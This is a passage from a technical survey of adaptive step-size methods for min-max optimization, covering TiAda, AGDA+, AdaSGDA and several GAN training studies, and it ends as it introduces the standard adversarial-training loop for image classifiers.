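For networks, Li and colleagues use a version called TiAda-Adam. It replaces the gradients with Adam's first moments and the sums with Adam's running averages of squared gradients. Each coordinate i of x has its own average vₓ,ᵢ, and its effective step size is

(vₓ / max(vₓ, vᵧ))^p × hₓ / vₓ,ᵢ^p

where vₓ and vᵧ are totals over all of a player's coordinates. Each coordinate of y is divided by its own average to the power q. There is no convergence proof for this version.

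The quadratic suggests that a proof would need further changes, because a running average can fall. When u changes slowly, vᵧ is close to u², so the effective ratio is about 2.3 r|u|^0.4, which goes to zero as y approaches its best response. TiAda-Adam should therefore settle where the ratio equals 4, at a distance of 4/r^2.5 from the stationary line. That distance is 4 for r = 1 and 0.013 for r = 10. Ordinary Adam keeps the ratio at 2r, so it doesn't have this problem with r = 10. AMSGrad's denominators, which Li and colleagues also list as an option, should avoid it too because they can't fall.

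The exponents also affect step length. Under a steady gradient g, Adam moves x by about hₓ whatever the size of g. With p = 0.6, the step is proportional to |g|^(−0.2), so a gradient 1,000 times smaller gives a step four times longer. Li and colleagues observe that Adam-type methods often become unstable near stationary points, though they don't mention TiAda-Adam specifically. They tested only the AdaGrad version on the quadratic.

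The TiAda paper's other tests on small functions used the McCormick problem from the NeAda experiments, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 added to the gradients. TiAda reached smaller gradients than AdaGrad and NeAda at every step-size ratio tested. Removing the maximum from TiAda's step-size formula made the result worse for every pair of exponents tested.

The TiAda paper reports a test on robust classification, in which a convolutional network was trained on MNIST against perturbed images, with the same penalty as in the NeAda experiments and a batch size of 128. It compares TiAda with NeAda and with methods that took either 1 or 15 steps in y per step in x. Across 16 pairs of step sizes for the AdaGrad versions and 12 for the Adam versions, TiAda had the smallest x-gradients. The gap was especially large when both step sizes were 0.1. But a small x-gradient doesn't show that a classifier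 resists attacks, and these runs didn't measure accuracy under attack.

The GAN experiment trained four-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with a Wasserstein loss and gradient penalty, a batch size of 512, and Adam's parameters at β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9. TiAda-Adam had a higher Inception Score than Adam at all three initial step sizes, and its scores varied less across them. Both methods updated the discriminator once per generator update, but in Daskalakis and colleagues' experiments on the same kind of GAN, Adam did much better with five discriminator updates than with one. The comparison therefore shows that TiAda-Adam helps when the two players are poorly balanced under Adam, but not that it beats Adam when they are well balanced.

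### Line search: testing each step before taking it

TiAda's step sizes can't grow back after a run of large gradients. A line search avoids this by trying a step, testing the result and shortening the step if the test fails. In minimization, the test is whether f has fallen enough. That test is unreliable in a min-max problem, because f can also fall when y gets worse. Testing Φ, the maximum of f over y, would mean solving the inner maximization for every trial step.

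Zhang and colleagues' AGDA+ tests quantities it can compute from a few gradients. It keeps an estimate l of the smoothness near the current point, along with cautious estimates of the global smoothness constant L and of μ. The trial step size is 1/l for y and smaller by a factor of order (L/μ)⁴ for x. AGDA+ then checks whether f and its y-gradient changed along the trial step no faster than l allows, and whether the lengths of the two players' gradients are consistent with the change in f.

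The second check depends on how far y is from its best response, which AGDA+ bounds from above using a single gradient step. If a step of size 1/L moves y by a distance d, the best response is at most (1 + 2L/μ)d away. After each accepted step, AGDA+ multiplies the bound on the squared distance by 1 − μ/(2l), then adds a term proportional to the squared x-gradient because moving x shifts the best response.

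If a check fails, AGDA+ raises l, by about 5% with the recommended settings, and tries again. If all checks pass, it accepts the step and lowers l by 5%, so later steps can be longer. If l exceeds the estimate of L, AGDA+ corrects the global estimates. Over a long run, AGDA+ needs at most three trials per step on average.

When μ is known, the number of gradient evaluations is of order κ⁴/δ², much lower than κ¹⁰/δ² but still higher than the κ²/δ² of GDA with known constants. The difference comes from the conservative ratio between the step sizes. For κ = 100, a ratio of order κ⁴ makes x's steps about 100 million times smaller than y's.

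Zhang and colleagues compared AGDA+ with TiAda on f = −10x² + 20xy − ½y². TiAda's step sizes soon fell below the safe values that a user who knew the problem's constants would choose. AGDA+ kept larger steps and converged faster, although in this test it was given μ, which TiAda doesn't use.

*Line-search and Adaptive Step Sizes for Nonconvex-strongly-concave Minimax Optimization*, whose handling of an unknown μ came up with NeAda, has a simpler test quantity:

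M(x, y) = f(x, y) + (c/2)‖∇ᵧf(x, y)‖²

Strong concavity implies that Φ(x) − f(x, y) is at most ‖∇ᵧf‖²/(2μ). It follows that

M(x, y) ≥ Φ(x) + ½(c − 1/μ)‖∇ᵧf(x, y)‖²

If c is larger than 1/μ, M is never below Φ(x) and equals it only at the best response. Minimizing M over both variables therefore solves the min-max problem, and the paper proves that the two problems also have the same local solutions and stationary points.

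On the quadratic, f is −½u² and M is ½(c − 1)u². When the ratio is too small, u grows, so f falls and M rises. A line search on f would therefore accept a step that a line search on M would reject.

The method can use ordinary GDA directions. Its trial step sizes come from a version of the Barzilai–Borwein rule, which estimates curvature from the change in the gradient over the last step. M can rise occasionally, and the method needs on the order of δ⁻² steps. In small tests on robust regression, it outperformed GDA with separate step sizes for the two players.

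Both line searches assume exact gradients and function values. With minibatches, noise can easily hide the change in f over one short step, so neither method can yet replace Adam for training networks.

### AdaSGDA: TiAda's maximum with Muon's directions

Zhai and colleagues' AdaSGDA again allows noisy gradients, and it changes the direction of the steps as well as their length. It takes the direction from Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024 and that has worked well for training large language models. Most of a network's weights form matrices, and Muon keeps a first moment M for each matrix. The singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ separates the directions in which M acts from their strengths, Σ. Muon discards Σ and moves along UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. In practice, it approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. For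 a single weight, UVᵀ is the sign of M, so Muon is a matrix version of the sign update.

In each step, AdaSGDA does the following, with X and Y as the players' weight matrices:

1. Compute both gradients on minibatches and update both first moments.
2. Orthogonalize the moments, as in Muon, to get directions Oₓ and Oᵧ.
3. Let kₓ and kᵧ be the lengths of the two gradients, capped at a fixed value.
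4. Add kₓ² to a running sum vₓ and kᵧ² to a running sum vᵧ.
5. Move X by −aₓOₓ and Y by aᵧOᵧ.

The step lengths are

aₓ = max(bₓ, hₓ kₓ / √max(vₓ, vᵧ))

aᵧ = max(bᵧ, hᵧ kᵧ / √vᵧ)

The floors bₓ and bᵧ keep the steps from becoming too short. The factors kₓ and kᵧ are included because an orthogonalized direction no longer shrinks with the gradient.

AdaSGDA keeps TiAda's maximum but not its unequal exponents. With both exponents at ½, the lower bound on the ratio, r vᵧ^(p−q), stays at r. On the quadratic with L = 2, where the maximum is always vₓ, the ratio would stay where the user set it.

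### The adaptive part of AdaSGDA never acts in its theorem

Zhai and colleagues prove that for nonconvex-strongly-concave problems, the average length of Φ's gradient falls like T^(−1/4), where T is the run length. The theorem fixes β, the floors and the coefficients hₓ and hᵧ in advance as powers of T. The table gives the step-size settings and their values for T = 10,000.

| | Min player X | Max player Y |
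|---|---|---|
| Floor | T^(−3/4) = 0.001 | T^(−1/2) = 0.01 |
| Largest coefficient allowed | T^(−7/8) = 0.0003 | T^(−5/8) = 0.003 |

Each coefficient is below its floor and is multiplied by a factor that is always less than 1. For x, this factor is kₓ/√max(vₓ, vᵧ), which stays below 1 because AdaSGDA adds kₓ² to vₓ before it computes the step. The same is true of kᵧ/√vᵧ, the factor for y. The adaptive term is therefore smaller than the floor at every step, for both players and for any T above 1, so the outer maximum always equals the floor.

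So the theorem in effect covers Muon with two constant step sizes, T^(−3/4) and T^(−1/2). The running sums, the cap and the rule taken from TiAda do not affect the iterates. The same is true, with different powers of T, of the variant AdaSGDA-VR, which reduces noise by evaluating each minibatch at both the current and the previous point.

The user still doesn't need to know κ, but only because the ratio of the two floors, T^(1/4), grows with the planned length of the run, T. On the quadratic, with one weight per player, each step changes the size of u by Laₓ − aᵧ, so u shrinks only if T^(1/4) is larger than L. For L = 20, the planned run must exceed 160,000 steps. In a run of 10,000 steps, u grows by 0.01 per step and ends about 100 further from zero. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound contains constants that depend on L and μ, but an adaptive rule should have corrected the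 ratio during the run.

The rate also looks better than it is because it is measured in steps rather than samples. The theorem requires minibatches of at least T^(1/4) samples. Reaching accuracy δ takes on the order of δ⁻⁴ steps with δ⁻¹ samples each, or δ⁻⁵ samples in total. TiAda needs as many samples with p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, and fewer with exponents closer to ½. AdaSGDA-VR needs δ⁻³ steps and δ⁻⁴ samples in total. AccMDA, an earlier method in Guo and colleagues' comparison, needs only δ⁻³ samples under a similar assumption about how smooth each sample's gradient is.

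Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on T and the growing minibatches are limitations.

### What AdaSGDA's experiments support

Zhai and colleagues trained image classifiers against perturbed inputs and removed one component of AdaSGDA at a time. The table gives the test accuracy in percent.

| Version | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSGDA | 89.5 | 80.9 | 40.3 |
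| No orthogonalization | 88.1 | 75.6 | 32.8 |
| No momentum | 86.4 | 76.0 | 33.5 |
| Fixed step sizes | 89.1 | 80.9 | 38.7 |
| X scaled by its own sum only | 89.1 | 80.5 | 38.8 |
| No cap on gradient lengths | 89.0 | 80.6 | 39.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from orthogonalization and momentum. Fixed step sizes do just as well on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points worse on CIFAR-100. Under the theorem's settings, the last two changes would not alter any step, yet they worsen the CIFAR-100 result by more than a point, where the reported spread is about 0.1. The runs may therefore have used larger coefficients than the theorem allows. The paper says only that the theory guided the choice of coefficients.

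AdaSGDA was also much less sensitive to its step size. When Zhai and colleagues multiplied each method's chosen step size by factors from 0.05 to 100, AdaSGDA's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST stayed between 88.2% and 89.5%. Muon's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 80.9% at ten times its best step size, and to 10%, the level of random guessing, at fifty times. If the scaling changed AdaSGDA's coefficients but not its floors, part of this stability is automatic, because the floor sets the step size whenever the adaptive term is smaller.

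In a GAN experiment on CIFAR-10, the FID after 70 minutes was 66.9 for AdaSGDA-VR, 75.9 for AdaSGDA, 79.2 for Muon and 134.7 for D-AdaST. These small GANs were far from fully trained, so the ranking could change in longer runs. For comparison, Beznosikov and colleagues' larger networks reached an FID of 14.6 on the same dataset with Adam.

The largest experiments trained language models from the OPT family on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The variable x is the model's weights, which are trained to predict the next token, and y is a perturbation of the vectors that represent the input tokens, with a penalty on large perturbations. The table shows the training loss after 70 minutes.

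| Model size | Muon | AdaSGDA | AdaSGDA-VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 5.84 | 5.67 | 5.46 |
| 350 million | 6.12 | 5.94 | 5.86 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.13 | 6.02 | 5.88 |

AdaSGDA had a lower loss than Muon at every model size. Zhai and colleagues say the gap widens for the largest model, but in these figures AdaSGDA's lead is 0.17 at 125 million parameters and 0.12 at 1.3 billion. A loss near 6 means the models were still very early in training, since it corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 400. The language-model results compare AdaSGDA only with Muon, so they don't show whether either method would beat Adam on this task.

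## GAN training: why Adam works without converging

Nearly everyone who trains a GAN uses Adam or RMSProp, although the theory so far gives little reason to expect good results. On the game xy, Adam with standard settings ends up on a loop around the solution, and nothing in Adam keeps the discriminator close to its best response. But plain gradient steps do much worse at training GANs. In *Dissecting adaptive methods in GANs*, Jelassi, Dobre and colleagues (2022) trained a residual Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, with β set to 0, a common choice for GANs. They searched over step sizes for each method, and plain steps still gave a final FID about four times as high as Adam's.

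Adam must therefore do something useful for a GAN other than converge.

### A separate learning rate for each player

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer et al., 2017), which also introduced FID, proposed separate learning rates for the discriminator and the generator, so that the generator changes slowly enough for the discriminator to stay near its best response.

Their convergence theorem comes from Borkar, who proved it in 1997 for pairs of coupled updates. Both players take noisy gradient steps whose sizes fall to zero, and the generator's fall faster. For example, the generator's step size at step n can be n^(−0.9) and the discriminator's n^(−0.6). The step-size ratio r is then n^0.3, which is 8 after 1,000 steps and 63 after a million, so it eventually passes any fixed threshold.

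The theorem's main assumption is that each player has an attractor, a point that draws in all paths starting nearby. When the generator is fixed at x and the discriminator follows its gradient in infinitely small steps, the discriminator must converge to an attractor λ(x) that varies continuously with x. When the discriminator is always at λ(x), the generator must have an attractor x⋆. The theorem also assumes smooth gradients, bounded weights and noise with bounded variance, and it concludes that the players converge to (x⋆, λ(x⋆)).

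Much of the conclusion is already in the assumption, because it requires that training would succeed with an ideal discriminator. The theorem shows that noisy steps of finite size reach the same place. The game xy doesn't satisfy the assumption, because for a fixed nonzero x the max player's gradient is constant and y diverges. Heusel and colleagues suggest adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With −(c/2)y² added to xy, y settles at x/c, x then moves toward zero, and the assumption holds.

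Convergence to a local Nash equilibrium is also in the paper's full title, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The earlier quadratic f = −½y² + κxy − ½κx² with κ above 1 satisfies the assumptions, so the two time-scale rule converges to the origin. The origin is a minimum of the worst-case value Φ, but it is not a local Nash equilibrium, because with y held at zero, f is −½κx², and the min player could lower it by moving either way.

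For Adam, Heusel and colleagues let β and ρ approach 1 as the step size falls, and they assume that the second moments are stationary, meaning that the typical squared gradient in each coordinate doesn't change. Dividing by √v̂ is then a fixed rescaling plus a little noise, and Adam moves like a heavy ball rolling with friction. This assumption makes the proof possible by removing most of Adam's adaptivity. The required momentum is also extreme, since a step size of 10⁻⁴ means a β of 0.9999 in the simplest version of their formula.

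Heusel et al. (2017) compare Adam to a heavy ball rolling with friction, because it averages past gradients. They credit the ball's velocity with protecting against mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of image. A moving ball can roll past the small regions of weight space where this happens. Adam considerably reduced mode collapse in their MNIST tests. But many of the best GANs set Adam's momentum parameter β₁ to 0, which removes the velocity, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

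### What the learning-rate experiments compared

Heusel and colleagues tuned the learning rates for several GANs, all trained with Adam, and ran each image experiment eight times. The table gives the best FIDs. WGAN-GP is a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, LSUN is a set of bedroom photographs, and r is the discriminator's learning rate divided by the generator's.

| Network and dataset | Discriminator rate | Generator rate | r | FID | FID with equal rates |
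|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1/50 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1/5 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, LSUN | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 1/10 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Unequal learning rates did better in every comparison, and on CelebA and LSUN all the DCGAN runs with equal rates eventually diverged. But in the DCGANs the generator had the larger rate, up to 50 times the discriminator's, while the theorem requires the discriminator's rate to keep growing relative to the generator's. Heusel and colleagues answer that a learning rate doesn't directly measure how much one player disturbs the other. That is true, but it means that almost any ratio that works would be consistent with the theory.

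The WGAN-GP results don't show the benefit of a faster discriminator either. The runs with equal learning rates made five discriminator updates per generator update, and the runs with unequal rates made one. Since Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per step, each discriminator weight could move about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per generator update with equal rates and 3 × 10⁻⁴ with unequal rates, so by this measure the discriminator was slower with unequal rates. Those runs also made four fewer discriminator updates per generator update, which helps in a comparison by training time.

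A difference in curvature explains their toy example more simply than time scales do. They used plain noisy gradient steps on the function (1 + x²)(100 − y²), which has a saddle point at the origin. A learning rate of 0.01 for both variables failed, 0.001 for both was slow, and 0.0001 for x with 0.01 for y worked best. At the saddle point the curvature is 200 in x and 2 in y, so a step size of 0.01 is exactly the stability limit for x on its own. The best pair of rates shrinks both variables by 2% per step, which corrects the difference in scale. Adam's division would largely have corrected it anyway.

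All the GAN runs used Adam, whether the rates were equal or unequal, so they show that tuning r under Adam is worthwhile but can't explain why Adam beats plain gradient steps.

### Adam's step length with the plain gradient's direction

Jelassi and colleagues addressed that question with grafting, a technique that Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2020. Grafting runs two optimizers on the same gradients and builds a step with the length of one and the direction of the other. Write g for a player's gradient and a for Adam's normalized gradient, m̂/√v̂. For the generator, the grafted step is

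x ← x − h ‖a‖ g/‖g‖

and the discriminator does the same with a plus sign. Each coordinate keeps its share of the plain gradient, and Adam only decides how far the player moves. The calculation can treat all of a player's weights as one vector or handle each layer separately.

This combination matched Adam on the Wasserstein GAN with both datasets. It also matched Adam on StyleGAN2, a much larger model, which Jelassi and colleagues trained on 128-by-128-pixel images of faces and churches. Adam's per-coordinate scaling therefore seems to matter much less for GANs than its overall step length.

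The reverse combination, which took Adam's direction and the plain step's length, diverged after one step. It failed too quickly to show much about how Adam's direction would perform at a workable length, so the successful combination is the better evidence.

Normalized GDA simplifies the method further by dropping ‖a‖, so each player moves a fixed distance h along its own gradient, whatever the gradient's size. On the Wasserstein GAN, it did slightly better than the grafted method, by 2 to 3 points of FID. The length of Adam's steps hardly changed there after the first ten steps, so a constant could replace it. On StyleGAN2, the length fluctuated a lot during training, and normalized GDA performed worse than Adam.

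Normalization fixes the distance each player moves per step, so the ratio r that the user sets holds for the whole run, even if one player's gradients become a thousand times larger than the other's. It does not make the players converge. On xy, for example, each player has a single variable, so normalized GDA is the sign update, which drifts away from the solution.

### Better images away from equilibrium

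To test whether convergence and image quality correlate, Jelassi and colleagues trained a DCGAN on CIFAR-10 with Adam for 100 epochs, using many pairs of step sizes. They measured closeness to equilibrium by dividing each player's gradient norm by its initial value and adding the two ratios. This sum is 2 at the start of training and 0 at a stationary point.

The models with the best FID had r between 0.1 and 1 and didn't converge. In a successful run, the measure stayed near 1 throughout. As r increased, the final gradients got smaller and the images got worse. In the DCGAN rows of the table above, the best learning rate for the discriminator was also lower than the generator's, although both papers describe a faster discriminator as the usual choice.

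The small gradients in the bad runs may not mean that the players had found an equilibrium, though. With the original GAN loss, both players have almost no gradient when the discriminator separates real from generated images almost perfectly, which a very fast discriminator could easily do. Either way, a user who chose between these models by the size of their gradients would have picked the wrong ones.

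### A data set with two modes

Jelassi and colleagues also built a small GAN for which they could prove that normalization helps. Each real data point is one of two slightly correlated vectors, u₁ or u₂. The generator has a list of vectors v, and its random input nearly always picks one of them as the output. The discriminator has its own list of vectors w. It sums the cubes of their inner products with a sample, rescales the sum and turns it into a probability. The cube is the lowest power that works, because the generator can fool a linear or quadratic discriminator by matching only the mean and covariance of the data.

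With plain gradient steps, the generator fails for every choice of small step sizes. If the discriminator's step size is at least as large as the generator's, every output points along u₁ + u₂, a blend of the two modes that isn't in the data. If it is smaller, the outputs are almost unrelated to either mode. With normalized steps and a discriminator slightly faster than the generator, the generator produces both u₁ and u₂, each with non-negligible probability.

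The cubes cause the trouble for plain gradient steps. Early in training, the gradient for a discriminator vector w is roughly ⟨w, u⟩²u, and the gradient for a generator vector v is roughly ⟨v, w⟩²w. Suppose v and w both have length 0.1 and all the vectors are aligned. The discriminator's gradient is then 0.01 and the generator's is 0.00001. Once w has grown to length 1, the generator's gradient is 0.01, a thousand times larger, so no fixed ratio of step sizes suits both situations.

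In the simulation with plain steps, the discriminator learned one mode during the first 20 steps while the generator hardly moved. Around step 25, one of the discriminator's vectors briefly pointed at a single mode. By step 40, the discriminator had shifted to u₁ + u₂, its best direction while the generator is still untrained, and the generator then learned the same direction. Normalized steps make the generator fast enough to learn the single mode before the discriminator shifts.

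This conflicts with the argument for a fast discriminator. Heusel and colleagues want the discriminator to settle before the generator has moved far, but in the two-mode problem this ruins the generator, because a settled discriminator has blended the modes together. This is a single artificial problem, with a small random starting point and one sample per step, so it doesn't refute the two time-scale rule for real networks, but it shows that keeping y near its best response isn't always good for x.

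The plain method converges to an approximate local equilibrium where its modes have collapsed. The good result for normalized steps holds after a certain number of steps, roughly proportional to 1/h, but the theorem doesn't establish that the players would stay there.

I find the normalization account the more convincing of the two as an answer to why people need Adam.

This explanation is based on a direct comparison of Adam with plain gradient steps, which the learning-rate experiments lack. The two explanations are also compatible, because Adam keeps the players' relative pace at whatever the user sets, and tuning the learning rates finds a good value for it.

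### When only the generator settles

Dou and Li (2021), in *On the One-sided Convergence of Adam-type Algorithms*, measured the two players' gradients separately while training GANs with Adam on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The generator's gradient went to zero while the discriminator's stayed large throughout, a pattern they call one-sided convergence. The images were good after 50,000 steps. This pattern would also be consistent with Jelassi and colleagues' successful run, in which the measure stayed near 1, if one term was near 0 and the other near 1. Jelassi and colleagues plotted only the sum, so their plot can't confirm this.

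To explain it, Dou and Li replace the Minty condition with a one-sided version. There must be some generator x⋆ for which

⟨∇ₓf(x, y), x − x⋆⟩ ≥ 0 for every x and y

so the generator's step never points away from x⋆, whatever the discriminator is doing. Nothing similar applies to y. Their reasoning is that a good generator can be a fixed target, but each generator calls for a different discriminator, so the discriminator has no fixed target to approach.

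The one-sided condition isn't strictly weaker than the ordinary Minty condition, since the game xy satisfies the ordinary condition but fails the one-sided version, because y(x − x⋆) changes sign with y. Wasserstein GANs have the same problem. Reversing the signs of the weights in the discriminator's last layer reverses the generator's gradient, so the inequality can hold for both the original and the reversed discriminator only if the inner product is always zero. For these GANs, the condition can be useful only along the path that training takes, where the discriminator scores real images higher than generated ones.

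Dou and Li checked it along such a path. They trained a Wasserstein GAN, used the final weights as x⋆ and y⋆, and computed the inner products at earlier points in training. The generator's inner product stayed positive, but the sum over both players was sometimes negative.

Using the final weights makes this an easy test to pass. With plain gradient steps of size h, the difference between the current and final weights is h times the sum of the gradients still to come. If we add up the inner products over the whole run, the result is

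(h/2) (‖Σₜ gₜ‖² + Σₜ ‖gₜ‖²)

which is positive for any function. Dou and Li used an adaptive method, so the identity isn't exact for their run, and a positive value at every point is more than a positive average. Still, the test says less about the loss than it seems to.

Their theorems cover extragradient with AMSGrad's denominators. Under the ordinary Minty condition, it takes on the order of d/δ² steps to find a δ-stationary point, where d is the total number of weights. With noisy gradients, it needs on the order of d/δ⁴ samples. Under the one-sided condition, the same rates hold for the generator's gradient alone, up to logarithmic factors, if the discriminator's step size also shrinks like 1/√t. That shrinkage cuts the discriminator's step size to 1% of its initial value by step 10,000. The two time-scale rule does the opposite and slows the generator relative to the discriminator.

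Neither theorem covers the runs that showed one-sided convergence, since those used ordinary Adam. A small generator gradient also doesn't guarantee good images, because a discriminator that gives every image the same score leaves any generator with a gradient of zero. The experiments with the new methods used networks with one hidden layer of 128 units, and Dou and Li compared the resulting images by eye with those from plain gradient steps.

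They also make a good objection to Liu and colleagues' explanation of why adaptive methods suit GANs. Assuming that the sums of squared gradients grow slowly comes close to assuming that the gradients become small, which is what their theorem is supposed to prove.

### R3GAN: changing the loss instead of the optimizer

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan et al., 2025) keeps Adam and changes the min-max objective. Its model, R3GAN, combines a relativistic loss with two gradient penalties. A relativistic loss pairs each generated image with a real one and depends only on the difference between the discriminator's scores for the two. With the usual loss, the generator can do well by moving all its images just past a single boundary, which encourages mode collapse. Pairing each generated image with a real one removes that option.

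The R₁ and R₂ penalties are (γ/2) times the average squared gradient norm of the discriminator's score with respect to the image, computed on real images for R₁ and generated images for R₂. They push this gradient toward 0 because a nonzero gradient would move the generator away from the data even after it has matched them. The older penalty in WGAN-GP pushes the gradient norm toward 1, so the generator keeps being moved even at the solution. Many of the GAN experiments above therefore used a loss under which convergence should not be expected.

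A one-dimensional GAN shows how the penalty works. The real data are all at 0, the generator outputs the number x, and the discriminator multiplies its input by y. Without a penalty, the loss near the solution is ½xy plus a constant, so the players circle the solution as they do in the game xy. Both penalties reduce here to (γ/2)y², which the max player subtracts from its objective, the same correction as weight decay in the two time-scale example. For γ = 0.1, the eigenvalues are about −0.05 ± 0.5i, so the players spiral inward, and plain gradient steps converge for any step size below 0.4.

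Huang and colleagues prove the same for general networks, assuming that the generator can match the data exactly. With either penalty, plain gradient steps that are small enough converge from any starting point close to the solution. The proof doesn't cover Adam, which they use for training, and Adam's division still interferes with convergence. In the one-dimensional example, with a long second-moment memory and a negligible ε, the effective step size passes 0.4 once the players are within about 7h of the solution, so they should stop approaching at about that distance. Lowering h reduces the distance proportionally.

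The local guarantee was also insufficient when training began from a normal starting point. Huang and colleagues tested small residual networks on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. The divergence in the table measures how far the generator is from producing each kind equally often.

| Loss | Kinds of image produced | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.08 |
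| Ordinary, R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.93 |
| Relativistic, R₁ only | diverged | – |
| Ordinary, R₁ only | diverged | – |

R₁ alone is enough for the theorem, but both runs that used only R₁ diverged early, and changing γ between 0.1 and 100 didn't help. The discriminator's slope on generated images exploded. R₁ penalizes the slope only on real images, so it can't prevent this while generated images are still far from real ones. Using the penalties together kept training stable, and the relativistic loss prevented the mode collapse.

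R3GAN's optimizer settings are conservative:

- β is 0. Huang and colleagues know of the results on negative momentum, but didn't want another setting to tune.
- ρ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 early in training. The short memory at the start lets Adam follow rapid changes in gradient size.
- The learning rate falls from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ in all but the StackedMNIST runs.
- The final generator uses an exponential moving average of the weights, with a half-life of about 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10.

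This rise in ρ is the reverse of the schedule that McWilliams and Gemp tried without benefit.

R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on faces at 256 by 256 pixels, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. In shorter runs, the new loss by itself lowered FID only from 12.46 to 11.65, and adding modern network designs brought it down to 7.05. The loss helped mainly by making training stable enough to replace the old networks with these designs.

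### Adversarial Flow Models and averaged weights

In *Adversarial Flow Models* (2026, first released in November 2025), Lin, Yang and colleagues trained much larger GANs, with standard transformers for both the generator and the discriminator. They attribute part of the instability to the generator having no single target. A GAN loss only requires the generated images as a whole to look like the data, so countless ways of assigning images to noise inputs are equally good, and the generator drifts among them. To favour one particular assignment, they add to the generator's loss a small multiple of the squared distance between its output and its noise input.

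Without this term, training diverged at every strength of gradient penalty they tried, with FIDs above 170 after 20 epochs on ImageNet. With it, the best FID at that stage was 54. They had to reduce the term during training because it also pulls the generator toward returning its input. After 100 epochs, FID was 8.5 with the reduction and 29.4 without.

They used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights, with β = 0, ρ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. They report that the optimistic optimizer of Daskalakis and colleagues and the unequal learning rates of Heusel and colleagues were ineffective, but they give no figures for either, so the evidence is only their expert judgment. However, in their deepest models, which pass data through the same layers two or four times, they divided the generator's learning rate by the same number.

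The generator now has two losses, and the strength of the gradient from the discriminator varies with model size, which upsets the balance between the losses. To correct this, Lin, Yang and colleagues use normalization a second time, dividing that gradient by a running average of its length, with Adam's ρ for the average. Adam can't do this by itself because it receives only the sum of the two losses' gradients.

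To handle the remaining oscillation, they kept an exponential moving average of the generator's weights with a decay of 0.9999. The averaged generator consistently performed much better than the current one. Averaging may help for the same reason it does in the game xy, where the players circle the solution. A decay of 0.9999 averages over about 10,000 steps. If the players turn by 0.01 radians per step, the average lies at only 1% of their distance from the solution, although the players themselves never get any closer.

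Late in training, Lin, Yang and colleagues also copied the averaged weights back into the generator after every epoch. On the objective xy, this would set x close to zero and leave y unchanged. Lookahead-minmax is similar but pulls both players back toward earlier positions. When training stalled, they also reloaded the discriminator from an earlier checkpoint, which gave the generator useful gradients again.

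For the largest standard model, FID was 5.9 at epoch 90, 4.8 at epoch 110 after they started copying back the averages, and 4.0 at epoch 120 after they also reloaded the discriminator. They also lowered the learning rate at both stages, so the improvements can't be attributed to either change alone. With extra guidance from a classifier, the model reached an FID of 2.38 in a single pass, compared with 2.81 for the best non-adversarial one-step model with the same architecture.

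It is less certain why averaging works on networks than why it works on xy. Averaging the weights of two good generators can produce a bad one if the weights are far apart, so the method depends on the weights moving within a region where the network behaves smoothly. Averaging also doesn't fully explain Adam's success, since Beznosikov and colleagues got fairly good generators from Adam even without averaging.

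### Is convergence the right goal?

Users normally discard the discriminator after training and keep only the generator, often an averaged version of it, so they don't need both players' gradients to vanish. The best DCGANs in Jelassi and colleagues' experiment had large gradients, and in the two-mode GAN, a method can converge to a local equilibrium where the generator is useless.

Stability still matters, though. R3GAN's penalties and the extra term in Adversarial Flow Models both prevented runs from diverging, and in the tests of negative momentum, the settings with smaller gradients also gave better images. A reasonable goal for GAN training is a generator that stays near a good solution, with averaging to remove most of the remaining movement. Few convergence theorems for adaptive methods address this goal directly, since they bound gradients rather than the quality of the generator's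 output.

The question matters in practice again because of diffusion models, which generate an image in many small steps. Developers often distil them into faster models that need only one or a few steps. Lin, Yang and colleagues note that many of the best distilled models still use adversarial training for the final refinement.

If training doesn't converge, the user can't tell from the loss or the gradients when to stop. Heusel and colleagues stopped when the FID of their best models no longer fell, and found that some models got worse if training went on. Lin, Yang and colleagues likewise report results for each model at the epoch with its best FID. This works for photographs because FID can use a network already trained to recognize them. For text, Heusel and colleagues had to compare the frequencies of short character sequences instead.

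## Adversarial training and robust optimization: where adaptive steps enter

Adversarial training, like GAN training, has a neural network as its min player. Its max player is much simpler, a set of small changes to the inputs that lasts for a single minibatch. The problem is to choose weights x that

minimize the average over (a, c) of [ max over ‖y‖∞ ≤ B of ℓ(x, a + y, c) ]

Here a is an input such as an image, c is its correct class, ℓ is the loss, and each input has its own perturbation y. The limit ‖y‖∞ ≤ B means no pixel may change by more than B. On CIFAR-10 the usual value is B = 8, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

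### The standard loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the loop that most later work follows. For each minibatch:

1. Start every perturbation at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed inputs.
3. Move each pixel by h in the direction of its gradient's sign, and bring back any pixel that has passed the limit.
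4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 several times with the weights fixed.
5. Compute the weights' gradient at the final perturbed inputs and take one optimizer step on the weights.

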